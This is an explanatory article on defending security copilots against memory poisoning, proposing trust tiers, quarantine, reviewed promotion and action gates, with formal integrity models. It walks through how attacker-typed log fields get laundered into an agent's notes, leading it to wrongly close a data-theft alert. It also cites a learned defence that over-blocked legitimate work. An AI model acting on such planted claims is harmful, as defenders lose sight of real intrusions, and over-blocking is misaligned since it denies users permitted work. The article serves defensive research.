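# Keeping agent-written memory apart from human-curated knowledge in defensive AI systems

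## What a security agent remembers and who wrote it

A security copilot is a language-model assistant or agent that helps an organisation's defenders sort alerts, investigate incidents and decide how to respond. Some copilots have a memory, which is text stored in one session that later sessions can look up. Some of that text comes from the defenders, and some comes from notes the agent writes on cases it has handled. These notes create a security problem because attackers write some of what the agent reads while it works on a case. A false statement that an attacker places in a log can end up in a note and mislead the agent long after anyone last looked at the log. One proposed remedy is to store the agent's notes apart from the material that analysts wrote or approved, and to limit what the notes can influence until a person has reviewed them.

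### The work of a security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems and handles its alerts. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Best practices for setting up a SOC (ITSAP.00.500)* describes the team's work as collecting event data across devices and cloud services, investigating and containing threats, and studying past incidents to improve detection. Its central tool is usually a security information and event management system (SIEM). In *To SOC or not to SOC?*, a 2023 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David S explains that the SIEM takes in logs, correlates them, checks them against rules and issues alerts, which analysts then triage to decide which ones deserve an investigation. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), the vast majority of alerts correspond to no actionable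 threat, and the first tier of triage, which either closes or escalates each alert, handles most of the volume.

Copilots take over part of this sorting. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Security Alert Triage Agent handles phishing emails that users report and, in preview, some cloud and identity alerts. The agent starts automatically when a relevant alert appears and examines the evidence. It leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges the alert malicious, and it marks false alarms as false positives and resolves them. The agent records its reasons either way, but a wrong false-positive verdict still closes an alert that an analyst may not have looked at.

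### How stored text reaches the model

A language model on its own retains nothing between sessions. It works from its context, the text that the surrounding software supplies for that session, which includes the operator's instructions, the alert, and the relevant logs. Memory is stored outside the model in a database of text entries, and a retrieval step copies some of them into the context.

In the common design, the software converts each new entry into a list of numbers (a vector), and passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. When an alert comes in, the software converts the alert, or a question about it, in the same way. It then copies the few stored entries with the closest vectors into the context. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists keyword matching and graph search as alternatives, and some systems combine several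 methods.

The closeness score measures similarity of subject and, unless a designer adds these factors, does not account for who wrote an entry or whether it is true. The model also receives trusted and untrusted text through the same channel. In the usual SOC arrangement, described in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026), the software retrieves a batch of logs or alerts, places them in the context and asks the model to classify them, summarise them or recommend a response. Evidence and instructions then arrive as plain text in one window, and the model has to tell them apart.

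### Three kinds of text, by author

Human-curated knowledge is material that a named person wrote or approved. It includes runbooks (written procedures for handling a given kind of incident), records of the organisation's machines and their owners, and verified intelligence about attackers. Text written by a model also counts if a named person approved it. In Microsoft's triage agent, for example, an analyst who disagrees with a verdict on a reported email can explain why in ordinary language. The agent turns the explanation into a "lesson" and shows the analyst a preview. The lesson enters the agent's memory and affects how it handles similar emails only if the analyst saves it.

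Agent-written memory has nobody behind it in that sense. It consists of the notes, summaries and lessons that an agent stores itself, and there are good reasons to want them. *REFINE* (2026), which presents a framework for triage agents, argues that triage depends on facts that are specific to one organisation and change quickly: which assets matter most, what the business is doing, and how analysts resolved similar alerts before. Fixed prompts and rules stop matching these facts over time. *STAIR* (2026) describes an incident-response agent with a database of past actions, each stored with the state of the incident beforehand and the action's actual effect, so that the agent can reuse what worked.

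Researchers often group agent-written memory and human-curated knowledge together. In the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), long-term memory includes both PropertyGPT, a system that retrieves human-written properties of smart contracts, and RefPentester, a penetration-testing agent that retains experience from its own failed actions. The two kinds of text are stored in much the same way but differ in who vouches for the content.

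The remaining kind is raw evidence, which includes logs, emails, file names, and the contents of suspicious documents. The SOC stores it because investigations require it, and outsiders wrote much of it.

Attackers can write part of a log, even though it looks like the defender's own record. A log line usually combines fixed wording from the program with values that change from event to event. When a login fails, the program supplies the statement that it failed, and whoever tried to log in supplies the username. *NLLog* (2026), which presents a detector for anomalous logs, assumes in its threat model that attackers can set values such as IP addresses and file names through ordinary use of a system, but cannot alter the fixed wording or switch logging off. Pandey and Bhujang add web addresses, browser identification strings, domain-name queries and email headers to the values that an attacker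 can choose. Their attacker needs no password or access to the internal network, because anyone can send a request to a public server, and the defender's own software then logs it.

Some SIEM products, as David S mentions, offer cryptographic checks that reveal whether anyone has changed a log after it was stored. These checks don't detect a false value that an attacker supplied beforehand, because the stored line has not been changed.

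### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, an attacker controls an account on a company's file server and copies documents to an outside address every night. The copying program has a description field, and the log records whatever the person starting the job types there. The attacker describes the job as an approved nightly backup.

Some days later, the copilot investigates a minor alert about a full disk on the same server. It reads the log, deals with the disk, and saves a note: "The nightly transfer from the file server is an approved backup," although nobody had approved the transfer. Five weeks later, a rule for unusual volumes of outgoing data raises a data-theft alert. A new session picks up the alert and searches the memory. The note appears near the top of the results because it is about the same server and transfer, and the agent closes the alert as a false alarm.

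Each kind of stored text has some bearing on the case:

| Kind of text | Who wrote it | What it holds on the nightly transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-curated knowledge | The backup administrator | A list of approved backup jobs, with no entry for this one |
| Agent-written memory | The copilot | The note that the transfer is an approved backup |
| Raw evidence | The copying program, with a description from the attacker | One log line for each night's job |

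The organisation had the means to find the truth, but a similarity search returns only entries that exist. It readily returns the note, but the agent would have to check the administrator's list to find that a line is missing.

For the harm to occur, the agent has to write the note, the later search has to return it, and the later session has to rely on it. The overall chance is a product:

P(harm) = P(written) × P(returned, if written) × P(relied on, if returned)

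A high value for the last factor alone is therefore weak evidence about the overall risk. Lin and colleagues report that an attack called InjecMEM on MemoryOS, a general-purpose memory system, succeeded 76.6% of the time when the search returned the planted entry, but only 35.6% of the time when failed retrievals were included.

### How this differs from prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker gets text into a model's context that the model treats as if its operator had written it. The injection is indirect when the text is in material the model reads while working, such as a web page or a log. Pandey and Bhujang tested this with synthetic security logs and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They found that planted text could change the model's label, summary or recommendation, and that summaries were the easiest to corrupt. The model produced each output once and stored nothing,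 so the experiment did not test whether planted text affects later sessions. The weakness of summaries is still a bad sign for memory, because a saved note is a kind of summary.

MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also distinguishes poisoning through a single thread of messages from poisoning through memory. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia told O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, that the effect of prompt injection typically disappears when the conversation ends, while memory poisoning "goes after what the assistant is allowed to remember afterwards". The two can also be steps in one attack. MITRE's *Memory* entry names prompt injection as a way to get a malicious memory stored.

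Persistent memory changes what a defender can observe. In the invented case, the disk alert in the first session was genuine and the agent dealt with it. In the second session, the agent read an ordinary alert and a note in its own words, and the attacker need not have been active that day. Lin and colleagues point out that the planting is over before anything acts on the entry, so a check on a single exchange cannot catch both. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of the security foundation's entry on memory poisoning, also places the danger in corrupted text that a system continues to trust over time.

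The note in the example also contains no instruction, such as to close alerts or ignore the server. It only makes a factual claim, and in a company where the administrator had approved such a backup, the same sentence would be true and useful. A filter that examines only the wording cannot tell the two cases apart, because they differ in what the administrator decided. This kind of attack needs no hidden commands, so defences that search for them can miss it. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* entry lists false or misleading information alongside malicious instructions as content that an attacker may plant. Lin and colleagues also cite work by Karunanidhi (2026) in which plain false assertions got past the content screening under test.

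An agent may believe a note partly because writing a claim down can strengthen it. Lin and colleagues describe a test by Mao and colleagues (2026) in which a user makes a claim in one session and the researchers question the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had, and when the researchers edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less. In the backup case, the agent's note left out where the claim came from. A careful note would have recorded that the words "approved backup" appear in the description field, which the person starting the job fills in. Such a note would be accurate, but it would hardly justify closing a data-theft alert.

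In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from anything that merely influenced it. They observe that a false memory item can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. A complete record of the second session would show that the note led to the closure, but not that the closure was justified.

### Mistakes without an attacker

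None of this requires an attacker. Suppose the administrator had approved a backup on a different server and the copilot confused the two. It would save the same note, the same search would return it, and a real theft could go unnoticed. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, observed a version of this in SED, a defence that learns security rules from harmful episodes and stores them for later use. The component that judges episodes sometimes labelled legitimate but security-sensitive behaviour as harmful. SED then derived restrictive rules from those episodes, which made the protected agent less useful. Here the error led to blocking too much, whereas the backup note could let a theft through, and the tests used simulated workplace tools, not a SOC. But the rules entered memory through SED's normal learning process, and a search for malicious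 content would have found none.

Wrong entries can also lead to more wrong entries. In an experiment by Shang and colleagues (2026), summarised by Lin and colleagues, an agent repeatedly distilled new skills from its earlier ones. Deleting the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, and also deleting everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

### The proposal and its costs

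The proposal is to sort stored text into trust tiers, each with its own rules on who may write entries and what those entries may influence. Human-curated knowledge goes into a trusted tier and the agent's notes into a lower one. A new note starts in quarantine, where it cannot influence other cases. An analyst then checks it, preferably against something other than the evidence it came from, and may promote it to the trusted tier, corrected if necessary. Each entry returned by a search carries a label showing its status and the channel its content came from. In the backup case, the analyst would have compared the note with the administrator's list before any other session could use it. Because the rules depend on who wrote an entry and who has checked it, they apply equally to planted falsehoods and honest mistakes.

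Holding back a note can also mean losing knowledge. If the nightly transfer had been an approved backup, the note would have been correct, and holding it back would leave analysts to clear the same false alarm every night. Lin and colleagues warn that defences can discard legitimate memory along with the bad. In Karunanidhi's experiments, heavier penalties on untrusted sources could recover accuracy but could also exclude legitimate evidence from those sources.

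Review also takes time. SOCs adopt copilots because they have more alerts than analysts can get through, and each note that needs approval uses up some of the time the copilot saves. Checking the backup note properly means finding the administrator's list or asking the administrator. A reviewer with a long queue may approve the note because it sounds plausible, which would put a false statement in the trusted tier under a person's name.

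## How a tiered knowledge store works

A tiered store has to control a note when the agent saves it, when an analyst reviews it, when a later search might return it, and when the agent is about to act on it. Most published mechanisms for these steps come from work on general-purpose agents. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) is the proposal closest to SOC work. It keeps agents' own memory apart from the organisation's approved memory, and an analyst has to countersign anything before it enters the approved part. Fatouros and colleagues have specified the architecture and a test plan, but they have not yet run the tests.

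### What a record holds

Later steps can apply rules only to facts that the store recorded when the note came in. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, finds that researchers mostly study saving as a matter of extracting and organising content, and overlook it as the moment to attach a source and a level of authority. A workable record has about eight fields, filled in here for the note from the backup example:

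| Field | What it holds | Value for the backup note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | The claim itself | "The nightly transfer from the file server is an approved backup" |
| Author | The person or agent that wrote the text | The copilot |
| Origin label | The channel the content came from | File-server log, which outsiders can influence |
| Source evidence | References to the material behind the claim | The log lines for the nightly job |
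| Scope | The cases in which the entry may appear | The disk alert only |
| Status | Its stage in the review process | Unreviewed |
| Reviewer | Who decided on it, when and why | Empty |
| Expiry | The date after which searches ignore it | 90 days after writing |

The store needs separate fields for author and origin because the copilot wrote the note but took its content from a log that an attacker had influenced. If it recorded only the author, the note would appear to come from a trusted internal system.

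*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a more elaborate record. It lists the writer, a trust level, the earlier entries that the new one draws on, and a fingerprint of the source data that would change if anyone altered the data. The writer signs the record cryptographically so that the software can detect forged or edited entries. Amazon's cloud guidance, *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* (AWS), also recommends signing sensitive entries and checking the signature on every read. As with stored logs, these checks miss content that was false from the start. Ouyang and Hou point out that an agent's summary of poisoned material would carry a valid signature.

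The source-evidence field is best filled with references rather than copies, which Fatouros and colleagues avoid because they would spread sensitive material. A reference also lets a reviewer open the original log line and see which part the attacker could have typed. A history of changes is also useful. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a memory system for several cooperating agents, stores a list of every modification with each entry, including the time and the agent responsible, so an investigator can find everything a compromised agent changed.

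Fields are of little use if software may leave them blank. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for exchanging memory between agent systems. Each review records the reviewer's identity, the decision, the time and an optional reason. But the source field is also optional and human approval is off by default, so an operator who wants tiers has to require both.

Expiry limits how long an error can last. A 30-day limit would have removed the backup note before the theft alert in week five. But it would not have been dependable protection, because the attacker's job ran every night and the copilot could have written the same note again.

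### The tiers and the write rule

The design has four tiers. Three match the kinds of text in the backup example, and the other holds the agent's instructions and permissions.

| Tier | Who may write to it | What it may influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating rules | Administrators, while the agent is not running | Everything the agent does |
| Curated knowledge | Analysts and other named owners, directly or by promoting a note | Any case within the entry's scope, including consequential actions |
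| Agent notes | The agent | The case in which the agent wrote them, until an analyst promotes them |
| Raw evidence | Logging and mail systems, with some content from outsiders | The current investigation, as material to examine |

The top tier follows *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026), a study of malicious text that spreads between agents through their stored files. Zha and Wang treat the files that define an agent's identity and policy as sealed. The running agent has no permission to change them, and updates arrive only through a separate administrative channel.

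For the other tiers, the software around the model sets the origin label according to the channel that delivered the content. Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) set out this rule in *ClawMMU* for a protection layer they have designed but not yet built. Anything from a tool call or web search gets the lowest level of authority, called Evidence, and the model may read it but not act on it. The user's own messages get the highest level. Wording doesn't affect the level, so an attacker can't raise it by typing "approved" into a description field.

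Notes need a further rule because the model writes them from other material. Hu and colleagues give derived text the authority of its least authoritative input, and they count the model as an input with the lowest authority because planted text can steer what it writes. Everything the model saves therefore starts as Evidence, even a faithful summary of an approved runbook. The rule is coarse, but nobody has to judge which source influenced which sentence.

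Ouyang and Hou try to be more selective. Their software records which entries were in the context when the agent wrote and gives each a weight between 0 and 1, an estimate of how strongly it influenced the result. The new entry inherits the least trusted label among the sources whose weight exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the attacker's log line gets a weight of 0.9. The backup note then inherits the log's untrusted label. If the log line's weight is 0.2 instead and no other source passes the threshold, the rule labels the note trusted. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that an attacker who can lower the estimates could exploit this, and they suggest that cautious operators make "untrusted" the default, which produces more false positives. A SOC has good reason to prefer the blunt rule, since most of its sessions read logs that outsiders can influence. Formal proofs about labels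 generally assume that the software assigned them correctly.

The second half of the write rule, which concerns permissions, has to be enforced outside the model, because planted text might cause the model to ignore a prompt instruction not to touch the curated tier. Amazon's AgentCore Memory service, as AWS describes it, divides the store into named partitions, and an access policy attached to the agent's role lists the ones the agent may use. The authorisation system denies requests for any others.

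The agent must also be unable to certify its own work. Lin and colleagues define write authorisation as a check that the system evaluates against a policy, and they explicitly rule out a self-reported approval flag. If the copilot could save a note with the status "reviewed", an attacker would only need to get it to write that word.

### Degrees of quarantine

The strictest form of quarantine makes an unreviewed note unreadable. In Munirathinam's format, a pending write stays invisible to every search until a reviewer accepts or rejects it. Zha and Wang put summaries and model-written notes into a candidate store that the software never automatically loads into the agent's context. The backup note would have sat there harmlessly for five weeks. But the agent cannot consult its own unreviewed notes either, which makes long investigations harder. If an incident takes three days and several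 sessions, the agent has to work out again in each session what it established in the last one.

A looser form lets the agent read a note within the case that produced it. Zha and Wang support this with leases, which give the agent write access for one task and expire automatically. Text stored under a lease may not set future tool calls, change permissions or create lasting policy. Limiting notes to their own case would protect the theft investigation as long as the software treated it as a new case. But SOC tools link related alerts and might attach the theft alert to the disk case because both concern the same server. The agent could then read the false note during the theft investigation, where it could do harm. Any design that relies on case boundaries therefore needs a rule for what happens to notes when cases merge.

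The loosest form of quarantine lets every session read the note but does not let the agent use it to justify an action. Hu and colleagues treat Evidence this way. This preserves the most knowledge, but it is not full quarantine because the note can still influence which logs the agent examines in other cases and how it describes an alert. Hu and colleagues say their design does not guarantee that the model will decide correctly. In a SOC, the agent might tell an analyst that the outgoing traffic matches a known backup, and the analyst might then close the alert. A control on the agent's actions would not catch this, because the analyst took the action.

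### Forms of promotion

The simplest way to promote a note is for a reviewer to read it and change the record's status to approved. Any text that enters the record after the reviewer has read it then counts as approved too. Memory systems often merge similar entries or compress old ones, so an approved record can later contain a sentence that no person has seen.

Approving the exact text closes this gap. When a reviewer accepts an entry, *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting persistent memory, creates a new copy of exactly what the reviewer saw, with a defined scope. The original keeps its label, and no later step can change the label or scope of an existing entry. Munirathinam's format adds a comparison with existing memory, so the reviewer can see what would change. A false sentence still gets through if the reviewer believes it. The backup note is short and plausible, so a reviewer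 could approve it, and the promoted copy would match it word for word.

A third method is to have an analyst restate the claim from the original evidence. The analyst opens the log and writes a new entry, which might attribute the words "approved backup" to whoever started the job. This removes any instruction hidden in the agent's wording and any confidence the agent added. It does not remove falsehoods in the evidence itself, so an analyst who takes an attacker's description at face value will repeat the lie. To confirm that somebody approved the job, the analyst has to check a source the attacker could not write to, such as the administrator's list. Restating is the slowest method, so a SOC might reserve it for notes that could justify closing an alert.

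A good review form can prompt this kind of check. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) had annotators record the claim, its evidence, how far the pieces of evidence depend on each other, whether the claim is valid, where it applies and any counterexamples, then a decision and a reason. Recording dependence is particularly useful for logs. By the fifth week, about 35 log lines described the transfer as an approved backup, but they were not independent confirmations because they all repeated what one person typed.

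Qi and colleagues also tested how much of this work software could do. Their system, GovMem, groups observations that share a source, looks for counterevidence, and promotes the candidate, rejects it or sends it to a person. On 120 candidate memories from their own projects, 3.2% of the entries GovMem promoted should not have been promoted, compared with 37.1% for a rule that checked only source and scope. GovMem achieved this by sending 69% of the candidates to people. A much simpler rule, which sent every candidate without independent support to review, had an error rate of 3.3% and sent only 49% to people. A SOC could reasonably start with the simpler rule.

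A harder test used 133 candidates from public runs of coding agents. Two reviewers labelled all of them, settled their disagreements, and judged none safe to promote automatically, not even the 11 that had passed the automatic verification step. Many were debugging remarks, file listings or standard program output. Qi and colleagues chose these candidates as a stress test, and SOC notes may be better, so the result does not predict what share of a SOC's notes would be worth keeping. It is still evidence against letting software promote free-form notes on its own.

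Reviewers may also be tempted to automate their own approvals. Munirathinam's review interface has an optional feature that learns which patterns a reviewer always accepts and, after a set number of consistent decisions, accepts them automatically. If an analyst had approved 20 genuine notes about nightly backups, the feature could accept a false one without the analyst seeing it. The log would record the automatic decision, but only someone who checked the log would notice.

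### Typed promotion

Zha and Wang propose a form of promotion that depends on fixed rules and requires no reader. The software promotes a candidate c from the untrusted store to the trusted one only if it meets five conditions:

Promote(c) = 1 if and only if Schema(c) ∧ SourceAllowed(c) ∧ ScopeAllowed(c) ∧ Auth(c) ≤ A_max ∧ TTL(c) ≤ T_max

A candidate for trusted memory must fit a predefined structure, come from a permitted source and apply only where the policy allows. Its authority and lifetime must also stay below set limits. Free-form instructions for the future, commands, changes to permissions and rules that affect other users all fail the structure check. The model can propose candidates but cannot authorise them or influence how the software classifies them. When a session loads trusted memory, the software shows the model only a fixed selection of the approved fields, never the raw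 candidate text.

Zha and Wang added this mechanism, along with their other defences, to one of the three agent frameworks they had attacked. Together, the defences blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They report that ordinary work continued, but give no measurements of lost usefulness. Their attacks had to carry instructions to spread, and the structure check could reject those instructions.

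The backup note contains no instruction. Suppose the store's structure for scheduled jobs has fields for the server, the time and whether the job is approved. The value "approved" fits that structure whether or not it is true, so the condition on sources would have to stop the note. The policy could allow only the administrator's list to supply the approval field, and the software would then reject the note without anyone reading it. Somebody has to write such a rule in advance for each kind of fact, and the rule protects only the fields its authors thought to restrict.

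Zha and Wang concede that confining trusted memory to structured, low-authority entries may make it less expressive than free-form memory, and they present this as a deliberate trade of usability for safety. This limit would matter in security work. An experienced analyst might want the agent to remember that disk alerts on one server usually follow the month-end export, but that the same alert deserves a closer look if the finance team has delayed the export. That lesson does not fit easily into a few fields. A SOC could use typed promotion for simple facts about machines and jobs and send lessons like this one to a reviewer.

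### What a search returns

Once notes and curated entries are in the store, the designer has to decide how a search treats them. The simplest choice is to exclude entries that should not be used in the current case. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a memory test for software-writing agents, describes a retrieval step that first drops entries that are inactive, expired, out of scope, replaced by newer ones or awaiting review, then ranks the rest by several factors, including whether a person has verified them. This order is sensible because an entry that breaks a rule stays out however high its similarity score is. The tests could not show that the exclusions helped, because there were no harmful retrievals in any condition and the comparison with a plain similarity search was not run.

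A tiered store can also keep unreviewed notes in the results but rank them lower by subtracting a penalty from their similarity scores. If the backup note scores 0.90 and the administrator's list scores 0.70, a penalty of 0.10 leaves the note on top. A penalty of 0.30 puts the list first, but it also puts correct notes behind curated entries that are only loosely related to the alert. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), which measured how much value a poisoned memory retains, found the ranking penalty it tested statistically indistinguishable from no defence. It suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text may come from untrusted sources, but did not build or test such a limit.

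With such a cap, unreviewed notes might fill at most two of eight places in the results, so an attacker could no longer crowd out the curated entries by planting dozens of notes. The cap would not have helped in the backup case, where a single note was enough.

Labels show the status of each entry without changing the results. Ouyang and Hou's software places every retrieved entry between markers that give its identifier and trust level. The model may ignore these markers, but a separate control on actions reads them directly and does not depend on the model's account of what it used. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) adds a second model that examines each retrieved entry together with its labels. The second model keeps an entry that contains a directive only if its source is trusted. The backup note contains no directive, so the second model would have to catch it under a different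 criterion, which targets unverifiable claims from untrusted outside sources. That works only if the note's label still points to the log.

The last option is to search each tier separately and show the results under separate headings. Agent notes then cannot displace curated entries, however closely the notes match the alert. In the theft investigation, a separate search of curated knowledge would have been more likely to return the administrator's list, and the agent could have seen that the list did not include the transfer. A designer can combine several of these measures, for instance by excluding unreviewed notes from other cases and showing the current case's notes, with labels, below the curated results.

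### The action gate

An action gate is a check outside the model that determines whether a retrieved entry may support a consequential action. This check is separate from the decision to store the entry. For example, a security operations center might keep a note about a past incident for reference but not want the agent to isolate a server based on it.

The designer first has to decide which actions count as consequential. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a system for security operations, lets the agent query logs freely. Reversible steps, such as quarantining a mailbox, go ahead after a second AI component has checked the reasoning, and a further class of commands requires an analyst's approval. Fatouros and colleagues also use three levels and place triage among the reversible tasks that the agent may complete alone. Closing an alert could easily fall into that group because it alters no machine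 and anyone can reopen the alert. In practice, though, analysts may never look at it again. If a SOC wants the gate to protect against the backup note, it has to list alert closure as consequential.

The gate then checks where the details of the action came from. In Ouyang and Hou's design, a policy lists the sources that may supply each sensitive detail. For example, the recipient of a payment may come from a trusted bill but not from an entry in an outside to-do list. The gate can allow the action, refuse it, refer it to the user, remove the untrusted text and ask the agent to try again, or replace the suspect detail with one from an authorised source. Hu and colleagues propose a similar check that assigns the lowest authority to any value the software cannot trace. They say the main remaining risk is an error in the policy. If its writer marks a dangerous detail as safe to take from any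 source, the gate will not check that detail.

These designs fit payments better than alerts. The harm in a fraudulent payment lies in the recipient's account number, which the gate can trace. A request to close an alert may contain only the identifier of a genuine alert, so any harm lies in the decision to close it. Hu and colleagues state that their gate protects the details of a call but does not control the model's decision to make it. A SOC would therefore need to redesign the closing tool so that every closure must cite an approved entry as its reason. The backup note would fail that requirement until someone promoted it. Even then, the gate would establish only that the cited entry was approved, and the agent might cite an approved entry about a different server.

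Zha and Wang avoid tracing by treating the whole session as contaminated once untrusted text enters it. From then on, the software denies high-risk actions or requires approval for them. In a SOC, most sessions begin with logs that outsiders have influenced. If alert closure counted as high-risk, nearly every closure would go to an analyst, and the copilot would save far less work.

### The backup note under two reviewers

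Suppose the company adopts a version of this design. Agents can read unreviewed notes only within the same case, a reviewer must approve the exact text of a note before it is promoted, and every automatic closure must cite a curated entry. The copilot handles the disk alert and saves its note about the nightly transfer. The software labels the note as derived from the file-server log, limits it to the disk case and places it in the review queue.

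The first reviewer opens the log line and sees that the words "approved backup" come from the description field. She checks the administrator's list of approved jobs, finds no entry for this one, and calls the administrator, who has never heard of it. She rejects the note and opens an investigation, possibly weeks before the rule for unusual data volumes triggers an alert. She also adds a curated entry stating that the transfer is not approved. If she had been on leave and the note had stayed in the queue, the copilot still could not have read it while investigating the theft alert. With no approved entry to cite, it would have had to pass the alert to an analyst.

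The second reviewer has 40 notes in the queue. He reads the sentence, reasons that file servers usually have nightly backups, and approves it for every case that involves the server. The software copies the exact text into the curated tier under his name. Five weeks later, the theft alert arrives and the search returns the entry near the top, now labelled as approved. The copilot cites it in a request to close the alert. The gate confirms that the entry is curated and that its scope covers the alert, then allows the closure.

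Here the tiers have made the false statement more persuasive than it was in a store without them. An analyst who later audits the closure will see that a colleague approved it and may not check further. The protection that the curated tier offers depends heavily on how often reviewers behave like this, which is an empirical question. The typed rule described earlier, which lets only the administrator's list supply a job's approval status, would have blocked the entry despite the reviewer's approval.

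The record does make the mistake easier to trace once someone suspects it, because it still shows that the claim came from the log and who approved it. For the clean-up, Hu and colleagues propose a counter on every entry, which rises when the owner withdraws or corrects that entry. Anything derived from the entry records the counter's value at the time. When a later search finds that the values no longer match, the software treats the derived text as new, unreviewed material. This would also cover any notes that the copilot had based on the false approval. It would not reopen the theft alert or recover the stolen documents, and Hu and colleagues list actions taken before a withdrawal as an unsolved problem.

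## What formal models prove about trust tiers

Formal models can test whether a false note that nobody has approved can support an action. They cannot predict what kind of reviewer a company will have. A researcher describes the memory store as a set of rules, lets an imagined attacker do anything the rules allow, and checks whether a forbidden result can occur. If it cannot, the proof covers every attack within the rules, including attacks nobody has thought of, but only for systems that behave as the rules describe.

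### Two older integrity policies

The idea of trust tiers goes back to military computing. K. J. Biba wrote MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) for the US Air Force, when work on protected computers mostly concerned keeping secrets. Biba wanted to stop untrustworthy programs from corrupting important data. His model has subjects, which are programs running on someone's behalf, and objects, which hold information. Each subject and object has an integrity level. Under his strict policy:

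- a subject may read an object only if level(subject) ≤ level(object)
- a subject may modify an object only if level(object) ≤ level(subject)

A further rule stops a subject from calling on another subject with a higher level.

The proof that these rules work is short. Whenever information moves from one object to another, some subject has read the first and modified the second. For the backup note, this gives:

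level(note) ≤ level(copilot) ≤ level(log)

Information from a low object can never reach a higher one, no matter how many programs handle it.

The strict policy also rules out promotion. An analyst who reads the note and writes a curated entry adds two more links to the chain, and the entry can rank no higher than the log. An analyst with a high enough level to edit runbooks could not read the log, so the job would be impossible.

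Biba described a looser alternative, the ring policy, which still limits what subjects can modify but lets them read anything. Subjects then have to validate what they read, and he expected someone to verify that their programs did so. A tiered store in effect applies the strict policy to the copilot and the ring policy to analysts. The copilot reads logs, so it cannot write to the curated tier. Analysts read the same logs but keep their write access because the organisation trusts them to check what they read.

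Neither policy guarantees that an entry is true. The MITRE report defines integrity as keeping to a defined code of behaviour, whether or not that code is good. It also warns that the strict policy protects data only to the extent that someone assigned the levels properly. The recent models have the same limitation.

*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) treats integrity as more important than secrecy for business records. Under its policy, trusted data may change only through certified procedures, and different people must carry out different parts of the work. In a tiered store, the review form is the certified procedure, and the work is split between the copilot, which proposes an entry, and the analyst, who approves it. This split is weaker than it looks if the analyst relies on the copilot's summary of the evidence. A better split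 would have the backup administrator confirm that the job is approved and the analyst decide whether to promote the note.

### Promotion as endorsement

In information-flow theory, endorsement is a deliberate exception to Biba's rule in which an authorized party raises the trust placed in some data. Human promotion is a form of endorsement. In this design, only the analyst's approval lets text that began in a log enter the curated tier.

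An exception is useful only if attackers can't trigger it themselves. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) takes this property, called non-malleable information flow, from a 2017 paper by Cecchetti, Myers and Arden. Louck applies it to memory as two requirements. Someone who controls only untrusted data must not be able to make the software relax its restrictions on that data. And only a party already trusted on the matter may raise the data's trust level, so the data's own content, such as the words "approved backup" in the description field, must not raise it.

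This property is harder to apply to a human reviewer. The reviewer who approved the note because it sounded plausible had the authority to endorse it, but the attacker had written the text that persuaded him. The other reviewer relied on the administrator's list, which the attacker could not write to. The software would record both decisions as valid endorsements.

### How an attacker launders a note

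Louck models a memory in which each item has a content, an origin, a scope, a time of writing and a class that determines whether it may support an action. Trust labels have a fixed order:

untrusted ⊏ agent ⊏ trusted

A defence D gives every item x one of these labels. The attacker can apply any sequence τ of laundering steps, none of which involves the consent of a trusted party. The defence is malleable if, for some item and some sequence,

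D(τ(x)) ⊐ D(x)

The attacker can raise an item's label by transforming the item. A defence is non-malleable if no sequence of steps raises any item's label.

The attacker has three laundering channels, each of which could apply to the backup case:

| Channel | What happens | In the backup case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-summary | The agent restates untrusted content in its own words | The copilot's note drops the description field and states the approval as fact |
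| Echo through a trusted tool | A trusted tool returns content that the attacker supplied | An internal job-lookup tool returns the attacker's description |
| Manufactured corroboration | Several untrusted items make the same claim | About 35 log lines repeat the description |

Louck's remedy resembles the rule from Hu and colleagues. When the software stores an item, it fixes the item's authority based on its origin, and everything derived from the item inherits the restriction. The software treats a tool's output as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and everything the agent passed to it was trusted. It doesn't try to track data inside the tool.

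That last rule has a weakness when applied to security tools. An analyst's copilot might query the log system for all of last night's events on the file server. Everything in the request is trusted, and the log system is an internal service, but the results contain text that the attacker typed weeks earlier. The rule labels them correctly only if the organisation leaves the log system off the approved list. The same applies to any asset database with a free-text field that an outsider can fill in.

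### What the theorems establish

The model's security condition concerns consequential actions, such as payments or changes of settings. An item of untrusted origin may authorise one only if at least k independent trusted principals support it, or if the user freshly authorises that particular action. A principal is a party whose word counts, such as an internal registry or an authenticated tool. Louck wrote the model in TLA+, a language for describing a system as states and steps, and used a program called TLC to examine every state the attacker could bring about. The model yields three theorems:

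- **T1, insufficiency.** Any gate that decides from an item's content, or from a record of derivation that depends on content, is malleable and allows a forbidden action. TLC found a route with three steps, in which the agent stores an untrusted item, paraphrases it and acts on it.
- **T2, necessity.** If the model does not fix the origin when it stores an item, a forbidden action becomes possible.
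- **T3, sufficiency.** If authority follows origin and rises only through k independent principals or a fresh user authorisation, no forbidden action is possible in any reachable state.

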